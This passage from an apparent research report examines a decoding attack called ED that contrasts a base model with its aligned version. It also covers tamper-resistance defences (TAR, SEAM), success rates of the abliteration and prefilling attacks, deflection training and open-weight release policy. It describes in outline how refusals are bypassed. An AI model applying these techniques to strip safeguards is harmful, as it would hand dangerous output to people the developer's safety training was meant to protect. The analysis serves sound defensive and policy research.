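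Developers who plan to release both a base model and its aligned version therefore face a trade-off. Including toxic text in the training data gave a better aligned model but a more toxic base model. DPO lowered toxicity by 22 points in the model trained with toxic text and by less than 3 points in the model trained without it. ED would start from the more toxic base model and have a larger difference to reverse, so the data that produced the safer chatbot might also make ED's output more harmful. The team did not test this, and their models were small.

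For the same reason, the harmful rate would be a poor measure of a filtered pair's safety. If ED still produced plenty of abusive text, the rate might hardly change even though the filter had removed the information that could help someone cause serious physical harm.

### Training models to resist tampering

Most work on more robust alignment for open-weight models tries to make safety training survive further fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues examined two such defences, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates short fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that it still tends to refuse after them. SEAM links harmful and harmless abilities, so that an attacker who trains the model on harmful answers should also badly damage its general performance.

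ED sets off neither defence, because both respond to changes in the weights and ED makes none.

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested both defences against abliteration and prefilling, two attacks that need no fine-tuning. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B for BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests.

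| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aligned model | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| With SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| With TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |

SEAM gave little protection against abliteration. TAR did better, but it is hard to say how much better, because Kuo and colleagues report 33% in one place and 77% in another on HarmBench for what appears to be the same attack on the same model. Even with ten variants instead of 96, chosen using separate test prompts, abliteration succeeded against SEAM on 70% of the BeaverTails requests.

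Kuo and colleagues did not test ED, so these results support the general point better than they predict how ED would do. Abliteration avoids training but edits the weights. Prefilling leaves the weights alone, as ED does, but it had only a modest effect on this model. It worked better on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, where it raised the success rate against SEAM from 3% to 20%.

They also tried to repair the weakness by adding abliteration to the attacks used during training. This reduced the success of abliteration and prefilling by 10% to 20%, but both remained a considerable threat. The defences also generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

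Developers could instead change what the aligned model does when it declines to help. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) reasoned that an attacker who controls sampling can suppress the words of a refusal. They trained models to begin as if complying and then answer a harmless question on the same subject. Asked for ways to rob a museum, such a model explains how museums protect their collections. They report that this significantly lowered the success of an attack that forces a compliant opening and blocks common refusal words.

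Deflection would probably not stop ED, because ED doesn't rely on blocking a fixed list of words. If alignment makes a description of museum security more likely, the formula makes that description less likely and the harmful alternative more likely. Deflection might even help the attacker. When the aligned model refuses, much of the contrast between the two models is in whether they answer at all, and deflection would shift more of it to what they answer. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it.

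Any defence built into the aligned model can at best make it useless to compare that model with the base model. The attacker can then drop the aligned model and go back to same-model contrast.

To do better, a developer would have to make the base model safer too, perhaps by including refusals in its pre-training data. That would leave ED less to reverse. But developers publish base models mainly to give researchers and people doing their own post-training a neutral starting point, and this change would make the model less neutral.

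### Accepting the risk

A developer might decide that ED adds too little risk to worry about, since anyone with the weights can also fine-tune them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, and once someone shares such a model, others can download it. But ED is simple to distribute, as Zhou and colleagues stress, so it could reach people who would never fine-tune a model themselves. Nobody has measured how many such people exist, or how many of them would find it easier to download a model with its refusals already removed.

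### Positions on open weights

The policy debate has mostly concerned whether developers should publish weights at all. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it wrote that open release, "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society". Zhou and colleagues quote this claim and dispute it. According to Toh and Jain, a 2024 review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and respond as models improved.

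Developers remain divided over whether to release model weights. Toh and Jain describe Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, though OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models. *Deep Ignorance*, on which the UK AI Security Institute worked with EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models, defends open models for their transparency, their value to research and their tendency to spread power more widely. It also accepts that safeguards inside a model will not be enough, because the risk depends partly on the resources and aims of people the developer does not control.

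Toh and Jain propose restricting access more tightly for more capable models. Small models for education could have open weights, models for research and business could be open or gated, and the public could not download the most capable ones. They argue mainly that a safety evaluation covers one model, while people who download it can produce any number of altered versions that nobody has evaluated. ED poses a similar problem without altering either model, because a developer can evaluate the base model and the aligned model separately and still not learn how the two behave in combination.

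In the United States, politicians have recently been more concerned about where open-weight models come from. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the report focuses on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compare the growing use of these models to the spread of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE through American telephone networks, and warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

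The House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) finds that companies adopt Chinese open-weight models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no competitive alternative. The committee does not oppose open weights as such, and its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). If these efforts succeed, American developers may publish more open-weight models, and some releases could include both a base model and its aligned version.

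No policy document seems to treat releasing a base model alongside its aligned version as a risk in its own right. The House report doesn't mention the subject in the headings of its five findings and five groups of recommendations. One finding warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, but that concern is about individual models. Toh and Jain come closer by asking whether a model's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning, but a model could pass that test and still be vulnerable to ED. Even without a rule, a developer that plans to publish both models can run ED on them first and then decide whether to release the base model.
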